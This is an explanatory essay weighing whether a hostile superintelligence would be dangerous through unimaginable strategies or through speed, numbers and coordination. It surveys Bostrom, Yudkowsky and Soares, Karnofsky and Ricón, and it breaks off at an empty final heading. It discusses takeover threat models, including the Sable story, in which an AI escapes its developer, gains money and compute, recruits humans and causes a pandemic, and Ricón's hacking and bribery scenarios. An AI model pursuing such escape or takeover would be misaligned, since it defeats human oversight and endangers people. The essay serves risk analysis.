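# Would a hostile superintelligence be dangerous in ways that hostile humans are not?

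## What is being compared: hostile people, hostile AI and unimaginable strategies

An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with human survival or with human control of the world. Philosophers, computer scientists and security analysts disagree about whether such a system, if it became far more capable than people, would be dangerous in some new way or only in the ways that hostile people already are. For comparison, a human organisation might have billions in the bank, decades of patience and a firm intention to kill everyone. States and armed movements have matched parts of that description, and some have murdered millions, but none has destroyed the world. What would a hostile superintelligence have that such an organisation lacks?

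"Hostile" is used loosely here and need not involve hatred. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist well known for warning of this danger, who points out that builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap stood have nothing against ants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce the same result. Extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action help with many different objectives, so a system may pursue them without valuing them for their own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a capable AI need not behave this way. Whether it would is a separate dispute, which doesn't have to be settled before asking what an unaligned AI could do.

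### What the organisation lacks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

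Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less. This definition answers part of the opening question, because such a system would out-think a human organisation however many clever people the organisation hired. It leaves open how much that advantage would help in a conflict with people.

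Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways for a mind to be "super".

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, one working day would hold about a thousand years of intellectual work. (Eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years, so the figure is about right.)
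- **Collective superintelligence** consists of a great many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A million copies of a good engineer, each designing and checking one part of a machine, would be a simple case.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better. Einstein gives a faint idea of it from within the human range: ten thousand average physicists, working together, would probably not have invented general relativity.

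The example of the physicists comes from AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, a short article from an introductory website, which measures companies against Bostrom's list of kinds of superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, since they can design every part of a smartphone at once. They have no speed advantage, because no number of programmers can write an operating system in a minute.

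Size improves an organisation's thinking less than one might expect. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital (an online reference work on AI alignment, with much of the material by Yudkowsky), shows why with two tasks. If a company as big as Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would have played not much better than that person and lost to the world champion. Designing an airliner, by contrast, can be split into parts, so Boeing does it far better than any one Boeing engineer could. The article argues that high-level strategy is more like Go. If that is right, the murderous organisation plots roughly as well as its best plotter, and often worse, because somebody inside can usually see a better plan than the one the organisation is following.

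A company's members are also people. As Arbital puts it, even a tobacco company employs nobody who would go along with being turned into paperclips, the field's stock example of an AI pursuing a single absurd goal. A manager who had a rival's chief executive killed would personally face the legal risk, while much of the gain would go to the firm. Part of what holds hostile people back is clearly that large projects need many people, and those people have their own interests.

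An AI running as many copies of one program would have no staff in that sense. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital systems can be copied without loss, including their memories, and that operators can start and stop copies at will and pool what each one learns. It is a further assumption that a million copies would never come into conflict, since copies with identical memories begin to diverge as soon as they do different work. This assumption seems reasonable for copies of a program with one fixed goal, but less obviously right for systems whose goals shift with what they learn.

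Some limits would apply to the AI as much as to the organisation. An experiment that nobody can simulate accurately has to run at the pace of the physical world, so even a mind ten thousand times faster than a human one would have to wait for bacteria to grow. Building things also takes time and energy.

According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the three kinds differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind with enough subjective centuries could design a better mind. Because a purely fast AI might not stay purely fast, anyone who argues that speed and numbers are the whole danger has to say how long that would remain true.

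### Known methods and three grades of the inconceivable

People who worry about "strategies no human could conceive" mean several different things by the phrase, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The baseline is known methods, which are ways of gaining power or doing mass harm that people have already used or described.

| Grade of strategy | Would people think of it? | Shown the plan beforehand, would they expect it to work? | Could they understand it afterwards? | Example |
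|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hacking, bribery, propaganda, war |
| Unpredicted | No | Yes | Yes | A chess engine's winning move |
| Unrecognisable | No | Not until taught further facts | Yes | An air conditioner, shown to someone in the 11th century |
| Incomprehensible | No | No | No | The same machine, shown to a chimpanzee |

Anyone who has played a strong chess program has seen it make a move they had not considered. They understand the move after playing through a few continuations, usually too late to counter it.

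Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who was asked how to cool a house could give sensible answers, such as running cold river water over some of the surfaces. But if they were shown an exact drawing of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a good answer. The design relies on how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure and on the fact that electricity can drive a compressor, and nobody knew either of these things then. Yudkowsky calls an agent with such options "strongly cognitively uncontainable", or "strongly uncontainable" for short.

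This example is about knowledge more than brainpower. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, and the householder could follow the drawing after some lessons in physics. So an agent can have unrecognisable strategies without being cleverer than its victims, provided it knows something they do not. Arbital allows for this in the case of companies, which are not strongly uncontainable unless they employ researchers who know secret facts about how some domain works. The murderous organisation could in principle become strongly uncontainable in the same way. A superintelligence would be likelier to do so if it could make a century's worth of discoveries in private, but that is a big assumption because so many discoveries depend on slow experiments.

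A chimpanzee can feel the cold air from an air conditioner, but no amount of teaching would let it understand why the air is cold. People disagree about whether any strategy could be that far beyond human understanding, and some philosophers think none could.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that people can know something about a smarter agent even if they cannot foresee its moves. The name honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter saying that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Anyone who could work out exactly what such a character would do would already have to be that clever. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making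 those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew that it would try to win.

Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about an agent's actions and confidence about where they will lead. In a thought experiment on the same page, you write down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Then someone swaps Deep Blue for a machine that picks each move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same in both cases, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random machine. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because its search has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from the random machine is probably a blunder.

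Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the point to the world at large in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with Stockfish, a current chess engine, which will predictably beat an ordinary player even though nobody can foresee its moves. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict, but the easier it is to predict that it will get what it was aiming for.

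Chess isn't enough to support that step. A chess game starts with equal forces, and engines have a long record of beating people at it. There is no such record for a contest between an AI and the human race, where the forces might be very unequal at the start. We should be only as confident of the outcome as we are that the AI outclasses people at the whole contest. Surprising behavior isn't enough to show that. As Arbital notes, a program may act unpredictably just because it searches among options that people handle badly, while being less competent than they are overall.

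Vingean uncertainty also does not apply to a simple enough task. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 19,683 arrangements. Many adults know a sound reply to every position that comes up, and two players who make no mistakes always draw. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* calls this a ceiling and says that a superintelligence could not beat a competent child at the game, because no better strategy exists.

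A rich domain is a field of action with no such ceiling in sight. *Rich domain*, another entry by the Arbital circle, sets two conditions. The options must be too numerous and too irregular for people to find all the best ones, and people's knowledge of how the domain works must not let them easily rule outcomes out. AISafety.info requires only one of the two. This difference determines whether chess counts as rich. Nobody can search all of chess, but its rules fix exactly what can happen, and even the most intelligent player can't move a bishop to a square of the other colour. A chess engine can therefore make moves that nobody predicted, but it can't exploit undiscovered rules in the way that an air conditioner uses physics people once didn't know. Biology and human psychology meet both conditions.

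A game played in the real world allows actions that its rules don't cover. In Arbital's deliberately silly example, a program playing noughts and crosses on an actual computer might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The ceiling on how well the program can do holds only if it can do nothing except make moves on the board.

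### Three views of the danger

The first view is that a superintelligence would win mainly through strategies that no human would think of and that people therefore could not prepare for. The second is that speed, numbers, coordination and unfamiliar reasoning would be enough for it to win, even if people already knew every method it used. The third is that intelligence gives much less power than the other two views imply, because power also depends on resources, physical access, time and other people's cooperation.

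One popular comparison fits the first two views equally well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that claiming people could control a superintelligence set on thwarting them is like imagining that small children could control an adult. But an adult can usually outwit a roomful of children with tricks they could follow. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, more clearly supports the second view. It argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win if their numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation.

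Genewein and colleagues mention a position close to the third. They credit Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the view that human-level AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not go that far, but it says the book leaves questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

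### Takeover and extinction

"Overthrowing humanity" can mean takeover or extinction. Takeover is the lasting loss of human control to AI, whether or not anybody dies. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki add a third outcome, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a civilisation with a future. They also stress that people could gradually and permanently lose control by delegating one decision after another, and could still live in material comfort.

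Takeover and extinction need separate arguments. Someone who predicts takeover has to explain why people could not win control back. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process in time and why no scattered population would survive and adapt. Showing that an AI could cause a terrible disaster, even a worldwide one, is not enough to establish either claim.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would most likely use up the Earth for its own ends and wipe people out in the process. If the AI already controlled the planet by then, killing everyone would take no further ingenuity, and nearly all the difficulty would lie in the takeover. Killing everyone while governments still functioned would be much harder. The AI would have to reach the most remote survivors against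 organised resistance, and if it had any goals beyond the killing, it would also need power stations that run without people.

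## The view that the main danger is strategies no human would think of

People who hold this view accept that a superintelligence would also hack, bribe and use other known methods. A summary by AISafety.info lists seven things an AI could do during a takeover attempt: make money, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself, invent new technologies (including weapons), combine all of these in plans better than any human strategist's, and do "things we've never thought of at all". The last worries holders of this view most, because people can at least try to prepare for the other six.

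Bostrom similarly sketches a takeover in *Superintelligence* but warns that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could write down, so the question needs to be treated more abstractly. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a detailed takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though they don't expect it to come true. The position is common enough that Cold Takes calls the argument from superintelligence and advanced technology the "standard" one, before setting it aside and making one that relies on neither.

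### Losing to a stronger player

AISafety.info's version of the chess argument uses Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years. As with Deep Blue, an amateur can't predict the moves but can predict the result. The argument runs:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding effective actions.
2. The world offers such a large and complicated set of actions that a better searcher keeps finding better ones.
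3. Anyone who faces a far better searcher in a setting like that should expect to lose, even without being able to say how.
4. So people should expect to lose to a hostile superintelligence, by means they can't name in advance.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction that humans cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any human.

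The unpredictability argument rules out only the exact prediction of every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance. He also quotes Bostrom, who doubted in the 1990s that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in every respect. Bostrom expected one to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought economic theory would predict some of the behaviour of several competing superintelligences. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simulated physical systems whose large-scale behaviour can be predictable even though no shortcut predicts their fine detail. Sometimes a defender needs to predict only the large-scale behaviour. For example, a bank can require two signatures on big transfers without knowing which employee a fraudster will approach.

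An amateur who plays Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but will usually lose in a way that beginners' books describe, such as by losing a piece or failing to stop a pawn from promoting. So the chess argument gives no reason to think that a superintelligence's winning plan would be of a kind nobody has described. It is equally consistent with an AI winning through hacking and bribery because it is better at them than people are.

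Critics also object that chess has fixed rules and equal forces. Proponents reply, with good reason, that a contest without fixed rules has more options to search, which favours the better searcher. Unequal forces are a bigger problem, since even a brilliant player can lose after starting with too few pieces. AISafety.info makes a relevant comparison with chimpanzees, which are physically stronger than people but would still lose to us if they all banded together in numbers equal to ours.

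But the humans in this comparison already have weapons, farms and armies. One unarmed person among hostile chimpanzees would be in serious trouble, however clever. The blogger José Luis Ricón makes a similar point about AI in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), which tries to argue for the danger without science fiction. He says a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in 17th-century London might not do much better. The danger comes from putting an AI in a connected society, where strangers can rent computing power and people deal with each other through screens. So the chimpanzee comparison fits an AI that already has a foothold better than one that is just starting out.

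It's also unclear what superhuman play would look like to the losing side. *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a forum post, suggests that it would look foolish rather than brilliant. Its example is chess computers, which valued the pieces roughly as people had since the 18th century, played ugly moves and won anyway. One commenter replied that only the older engines played ugly chess, and did so because of their limitations. Another brought up speedruns, attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible. Expert speedrunners exploit faults in the program, and their actions often look insane to a casual player.

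Speedruns illustrate an unrecognisable strategy better than anything in ordinary chess. They often exploit faults in the game, and a casual player would not expect such a trick to work until somebody explained the fault. However, finding these tricks usually takes many attempts on a perfect copy of the game, according to a further comment, and nobody has a perfect copy of the world to practise on.

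### What Vinge himself believed

Ricón says, as a "fun fact", that Vernor Vinge did not believe a variant of the view that now carries his name. This is probably a case of mistaken identity. Ricón thinks Vinge was replying to an old essay by Yudkowsky, and his reading list credits Vinge with a 1996 piece called *Will the Singularity be incomprehensible?* ("The singularity" is Vinge's term for the change that superhuman intelligence would bring.)

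The more likely author is Damien Sullivan, who was arguing with Yudkowsky on a mailing list that December. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky predicted "Powers incomprehensible from any human standpoint". Sullivan, under the pen name Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* that people could not invent what such minds could, but could understand it. He also had an essay on the subject on his website, in a folder called "vinge", which may explain the confusion. When the essay came up again two years later, Sullivan (1998) confirmed in *Re: The Singularity* that he had written it.

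Vinge's own statements mostly suggest the opposite. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. In 1998, replying to critics, he wrote that his intuition still supported the strong version of this claim, but that a "more level-headed view" seemed increasingly plausible. He was more confident of a mild version, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the exchange, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked to use the word.

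Ricón's remark is therefore partly true of the later Vinge, but Vinge never gave the idea up. His 1995 claim would undermine the chess argument, because if nothing can be known beyond that point, nobody can know that people would lose. Vingean uncertainty is the narrower idea that people can foresee the result but not the moves.

### The 10th century against the 20th

In ordinary chess both players know all the rules, so the game is a poor source of unrecognisable strategies. The history of technology is a much better one, and the second argument draws on it:

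1. People in the 10th century had much the same brains as people in the 20th.
2. Even so, people in the 20th century could solve many practical problems, such as cooling a house, in ways that nobody in the 10th would have recognised as solutions.
3. The difference was knowledge, and today's knowledge is probably incomplete too.
4. So an agent that knew enough things that people don't know now would have strategies that they could not recognise.

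Yampolskiy states the third premise by quoting Arbital's question about why anyone should think "we're the first generation to have the real true laws of the universe". If people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, our chances of containing something smarter than any human look even worse.

Even experts can fail to foresee a weapon that is only ten years away. Most physicists in 1935 would not have recognised a drawing of the atomic bomb as a weapon. Chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. But the project also needed more than a hundred thousand workers and some of the largest factories in the world, so scientific insight alone did not produce the bomb.

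The historical argument shows what a large lead in knowledge can do. Its main weakness, when applied to superintelligence, is that it doesn't show how an AI would gain such a lead quickly and in private. Modern people's lead over those in the 10th century took many generations of experiments to build.

Proponents also accept that people can sometimes predict new technologies. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing many of the next century's inventions. They add that this scientist would not have been "totally helpless", because scientists have predicted many inventions decades or even centuries in advance.

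### Does known physics rule this out?

Ricón objects that the air conditioner surprises the medieval householder only because it uses physics that the householder's society doesn't know. Today, he writes, "we roughly know the laws of physics", and he thinks it exceedingly unlikely that big regularities remain to be exploited. Most open questions in fundamental physics concern extreme conditions, such as the inside of a black hole, or things that barely affect ordinary matter. An AI trying to win a conflict on Earth with ordinary materials would be relying on the physics that people know best.

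In some domains, humans clearly know enough to rule out certain strategies, even for a superintelligence. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions very precisely, and they know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules. Arbital, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, gives the example of turning lead into gold, which no amount of intelligence should make possible with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

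The reply is that people can know the laws of physics without knowing everything that follows from them. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but the best moves still surprise grandmasters. Similarly, physicists proved in 1982 that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. The proof used only elementary quantum mechanics available since the 1920s, but nobody had noticed it for over half a century. But the discovery was a new limit, so it also suggests that unnoticed consequences of known laws can rule strategies out. Ricón makes the more general point that the laws of physics may forbid more than anyone can prove from first principles.

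I think Ricón's objection moves much of engineering down from unrecognisable to unpredicted. An engineer who knew the physics but had never seen an air conditioner could work out from the drawing that it would cool a house. For a strange enough machine, the calculation might take too long to finish before the machine was in use. That would still be a serious danger, but a different one from unknown physics, and better tools for checking designs would help with it.

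Ricón goes further and argues that people can foresee most of an AI's plan in outline, though its details and reasoning might be alien. He expects it to try to acquire resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet. Later it would need some way to give orders to humans, and it would plausibly build robots. He and the proponents may disagree less than they seem to, because they describe plans at different levels of detail. Limits on who can rent large amounts of computing power would work against many plans that nobody has thought of, but repairing a fault in a program requires knowing about that fault.

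The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe is huge and old, yet nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. If faster-than-light travel were possible, aliens from much further away could have reached Earth by now, and their absence would be even harder to explain. So their absence is weak evidence, as Arbital itself says, that no agent, however intelligent, can travel that fast. It might also mean only that there are very few civilisations. The argument has little bearing on a takeover, which wouldn't require faster-than-light travel.

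### Surprises in minds and living things

The objection from known physics is least convincing for human psychology and biology. Brains and cells obey the same laws as everything else, but nobody can use those laws to work out how a given person will respond to a given message. The third argument concerns rich domains of this kind:

1. Human minds and bodies are very complicated, and many of the ways to influence them are still unknown.
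2. When people discovered such ways in the past, the discoveries were often surprising.
3. A much better searcher would probably find more of them.
4. So a superintelligence would probably have unrecognisable strategies in these domains, even if physics held no more surprises.

Anaesthesia is a good example of the second premise. Chemists had known of ether for centuries, but few surgeons in 1800 would have expected that a patient who breathed its vapour could sleep through an operation, as surgeons showed in the 1840s.

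Proponents have suggested much stranger possibilities. On Nintil, Ricón quotes Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who imagined in 2016 that a superintelligence might find a pattern of buzzes and hums that would hypnotize anyone who heard it into doing whatever it asked. Ricón thinks scenarios like this put people off the whole subject. For the sake of argument, he assumes an AI that can't manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist, and concludes that it would still be dangerous. He has also offered $50 for each manipulation technique that surprises him, and suspects nobody will collect. So far that is only one person's guess, and a technique that worked only on particular people, after long study of them, might not look surprising on paper.

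I'd question the third premise most. If a domain is so complicated that defenders can't predict it, the attacker will have trouble predicting it too. A comment under *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* applies this to manipulation. Random events in people's lives can disrupt a plan that depends on controlling a network of them, so an AI would probably prefer a less chaotic plan.

A superintelligence could reduce the uncertainty by experimenting. An AI that already talked with millions of people could try many approaches on them and see which worked, and few of those people would notice anything odd. Biological experiments would be harder, because cells take time to grow and somebody has to run the laboratory. So if unrecognisable strategies exist in both psychology and biology, I expect an AI would find the psychological ones first.

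### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

The technology most closely associated with this view is molecular nanotechnology, which doesn't exist yet. The idea comes from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes very small mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into chosen stable patterns and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. GiveWell, which evaluates charities and causes, adds that its understanding of the concept is "highly limited".

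In a 2022 essay that Nintil quotes, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts with ordinary biological molecules and an unwitting human helper and ends with microscopic machines that kill everyone. He called this his "lower-bound model" of what a powerful enough AI could do. He wasn't predicting that the AI would choose this plan. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have every option people can describe, plus others they can't, so its best plan must be at least as good as any of theirs. If nanotechnology would be enough to win, whatever the AI actually did would be enough too.

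This reasoning works only if the AI could really carry out the plan that people have described. It also frustrates critics, because the AI might have another plan, so showing that nanotechnology is impossible would not show that the AI would lose. But the example would then no longer support the claim that the AI would win, and proponents would have to rely on their general arguments or find another example.

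Scientists have long doubted this kind of nanotechnology. In the early 2000s Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that the machinery inside living cells already builds complicated molecules. *For FAI*, a 2013 forum post from within the community that worries about AI, complained that talk of nanotechnology left "all the physics swept under the rug". A later post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to Yudkowsky and reviewed scientists' attempts to work out how to build such things.

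The most relevant dispute is about whether an AI could design the machines without years of laboratory work. The more exact methods for calculating how molecules behave quickly require too much computation as the system gets larger. In one standard method, the computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so a system ten times larger needs ten million times as much.

This doesn't prove that an AI would need the laboratory. Predicting how proteins fold is also extremely hard in the general case, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins without doing the full calculation. But AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. No such archive exists for nanomachines, so somebody would probably have to do a lot of experiments first.

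Ricón, who says he hasn't read Drexler's books, suspects that people's opinions on this depend on their training. In mathematics, philosophy and computer science, you can very often have whatever you can think of, so people from those fields tend to assume that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable. People with more of an engineering outlook, including Ricón, expect physical systems to be hard to build even when nothing forbids them. He adds that people who have to choose between reading a technical book on nanotechnology and continuing to dismiss AI risk will usually keep dismissing it.

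Living things would be a safer lower bound on what is possible. Bacteria copy themselves from simple ingredients, which shows that tiny self-copying machinery can exist. But people already know about the dangers of natural and engineered diseases, so a proponent who switches to this example makes the argument more secure but no longer has an example of a strategy no human would think of.

### The story of Sable

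Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar choice in their book. Its second part is a story set in the near future, in which a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable has a more human-like long-term memory than earlier systems and performs better the more machines it runs on, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's document about a retelling of the story. AI in Context left the long-term memory out of the retelling for simplicity and commented that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to make such a scenario risky.

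Sable escapes Galvanic's control, obtains money and computing power, and finds people to act for it in the physical world. It later causes a pandemic, and the survivors come to depend on AI even more. Technology far beyond today's plays its largest role near the end, when people have little chance of resisting anyway.

Most of these means are familiar, and so are the defences against them. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check that it isn't known to be dangerous, and that a great effort to secure the internet could make it harder for AIs to hide their code. Neither defence depends on predicting a strategy that no human would think of, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the world would use extra time well.

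Yudkowsky and Soares made the story familiar on purpose. They explain on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they were trying to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. In *Resources for Part II*, they say the story "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to get too fixated on one narrative. Alexander also treats it as an example with appropriate caveats in his Astral Codex Ten *Book review*.

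The warning is reasonable because a detailed story is unlikely to be right even if each step is plausible. If a story depends on ten independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the story follows one arbitrary route among many that lead to the same endpoint. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

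Having many routes helps the AI only if the routes don't all fail for the same reason. If nearly all of them require large amounts of computing power that nobody notices, or a lot of help from people in the physical world, then one kind of defence could block most of them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on vague theory, parables and fiction, which raises the question of how anyone could test its claims.

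Yudkowsky and Soares used familiar methods in their story, so readers can judge whether those methods would work, which they could not do with stranger ones. This leaves the case for unimaginable strategies to the more general arguments. And if Sable's methods would be enough to defeat humanity, a superintelligence would not need a strategy that people couldn't have thought of.

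## The view that speed, numbers and coordination are danger enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues for this view by considering AIs that are no cleverer than people. In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, he leaves aside why they would want to defeat humanity, and supposes that people keep building AIs that team up against them and that each AI can do whatever a human could do working remotely from a computer. He compares these AIs to highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who are trying to take down civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be alarming even if people could imagine every strategy it had.

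### Karnofsky's calculation

Creating an AI ("training" it) usually takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. So whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky works out how many from two figures, which he adapts from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra:

- Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.

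Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. The computing power used to train one AI could therefore run some 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. If the training took only four months, the same machines could run about 950 million copies at once.

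The result is a ratio, so an error in either figure throws it off by the same factor. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure and changing nothing else reduces the result to about 32 million copies. He says that using her central assumptions throughout would give more copies than his do, because he deliberately chose figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, found only a few other attempts at such calculations. It points out that the world would hardly change at first if each human-level AI needed enormous computing power, whereas a hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be more like doubling the US workforce.

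In 2022 these arguments were about machines that nobody had built, but estimates can now start from chips that exist or are on order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) that a company like OpenAI could deploy around 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many advanced chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027, using forecasts for a scarce kind of memory that the chips need. It then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run, where an agent is one continuous session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants.

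Li and Bye found that the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

The capacity is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed depends partly on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory and between one another, which calculations like Karnofsky's leave out because they include only arithmetic. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year for three years, it would rise almost a hundredfold. Better software adds to this growth,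 and Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware, spending and software together have been multiplying effective computing power by about ten each year. Another decade at that rate would make it possible to run, for each AI running today, more AIs than there are people on Earth.

So the numbers in Karnofsky's argument now look realistic, or even modest. His assumption about skill is harder to check. Epoch warned in 2025 that its digital workers could not fully substitute for people, and Li and Bye compare only hours of work. Their agents would also belong to many companies and run many different models, while Karnofsky's 300 million were copies of one model.

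Extra agents help more with some jobs than with others. A million agents can swindle a million people by taking one each, but they can't divide the planning of a single campaign as neatly. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of extra workers can finish it more than ten times faster. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which found that such limits could delay runaway progress in AI even with millions of virtual researchers. A hostile population of AIs would face the same limits whenever its plans depended on new inventions.

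### Ricón's stricter case

Karnofsky's AIs could still develop advanced weapons and do research on running more copies of themselves, but José Luis Ricón allows his AI less. In an essay on Nintil, he looks for the fewest assumptions that still make an AI dangerous, and he grants the sceptics most of what they ask for. He assumes that nanotechnology can do nothing that living cells can't already do, and that no remaining scientific discovery would radically strengthen an AI, so any weapons it designed would look familiar to an engineer today. His AI can improve itself a little, but it starts out close to the best that anyone can build, and it isn't superhumanly persuasive.

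That leaves speed, memory and planning. Ricón argues that a company like Google works less well than it might mostly because of the limits of human minds. An engineer can't also be the accountant and the lawyer. Nobody can remember all of the company's code, so some teams only build tools for searching it. People can't share thoughts directly, so they hold meetings. Staff leave and need replacing. As their numbers grow, the company hires managers, then managers of managers, and eventually gets office politics and whistleblowers.

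Ricón then imagines that everyone at the company could communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster. At that speed, its staff would do a century's thinking in a year. He believes that this company could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. He offers it only as an analogy for an AI, and as a lower limit on what an AI could do. In an appendix, he invites doubters to name any contest they could win against the company after it had a year to prepare.

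More thought doesn't help in some contests, since even a year of it won't make anybody good at guessing coin tosses. Ricón accepts this and thinks, more broadly, that intelligence brings diminishing returns in noisy environments. For a while this persuaded him that AI was not risky at all. He changed his mind because great speed and superhuman planning seemed dangerous enough, even without the powers he thought impossible.

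Perfect memory matters more than it may seem to. In one of Ricón's examples, an AI breaks into a shop's customer records and at once recognises the name of a senior official, whom an ordinary thief would never have noticed. The AI then knows something useful about where that person goes and when. Any competent spy could follow each step from there, but couldn't hold the whole world's public information in mind while going through a stolen customer list, let alone do the same for ten thousand others.

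The case is weakest on physical work. Ricón writes that without nanotechnology, an AI needs either human cooperation or a good number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage. He doubts that anyone can design great robots without trial and error and experts on site. These limits slow the AI down and make takeover a more realistic early aim than human extinction.

### Alien reasons, recognisable steps

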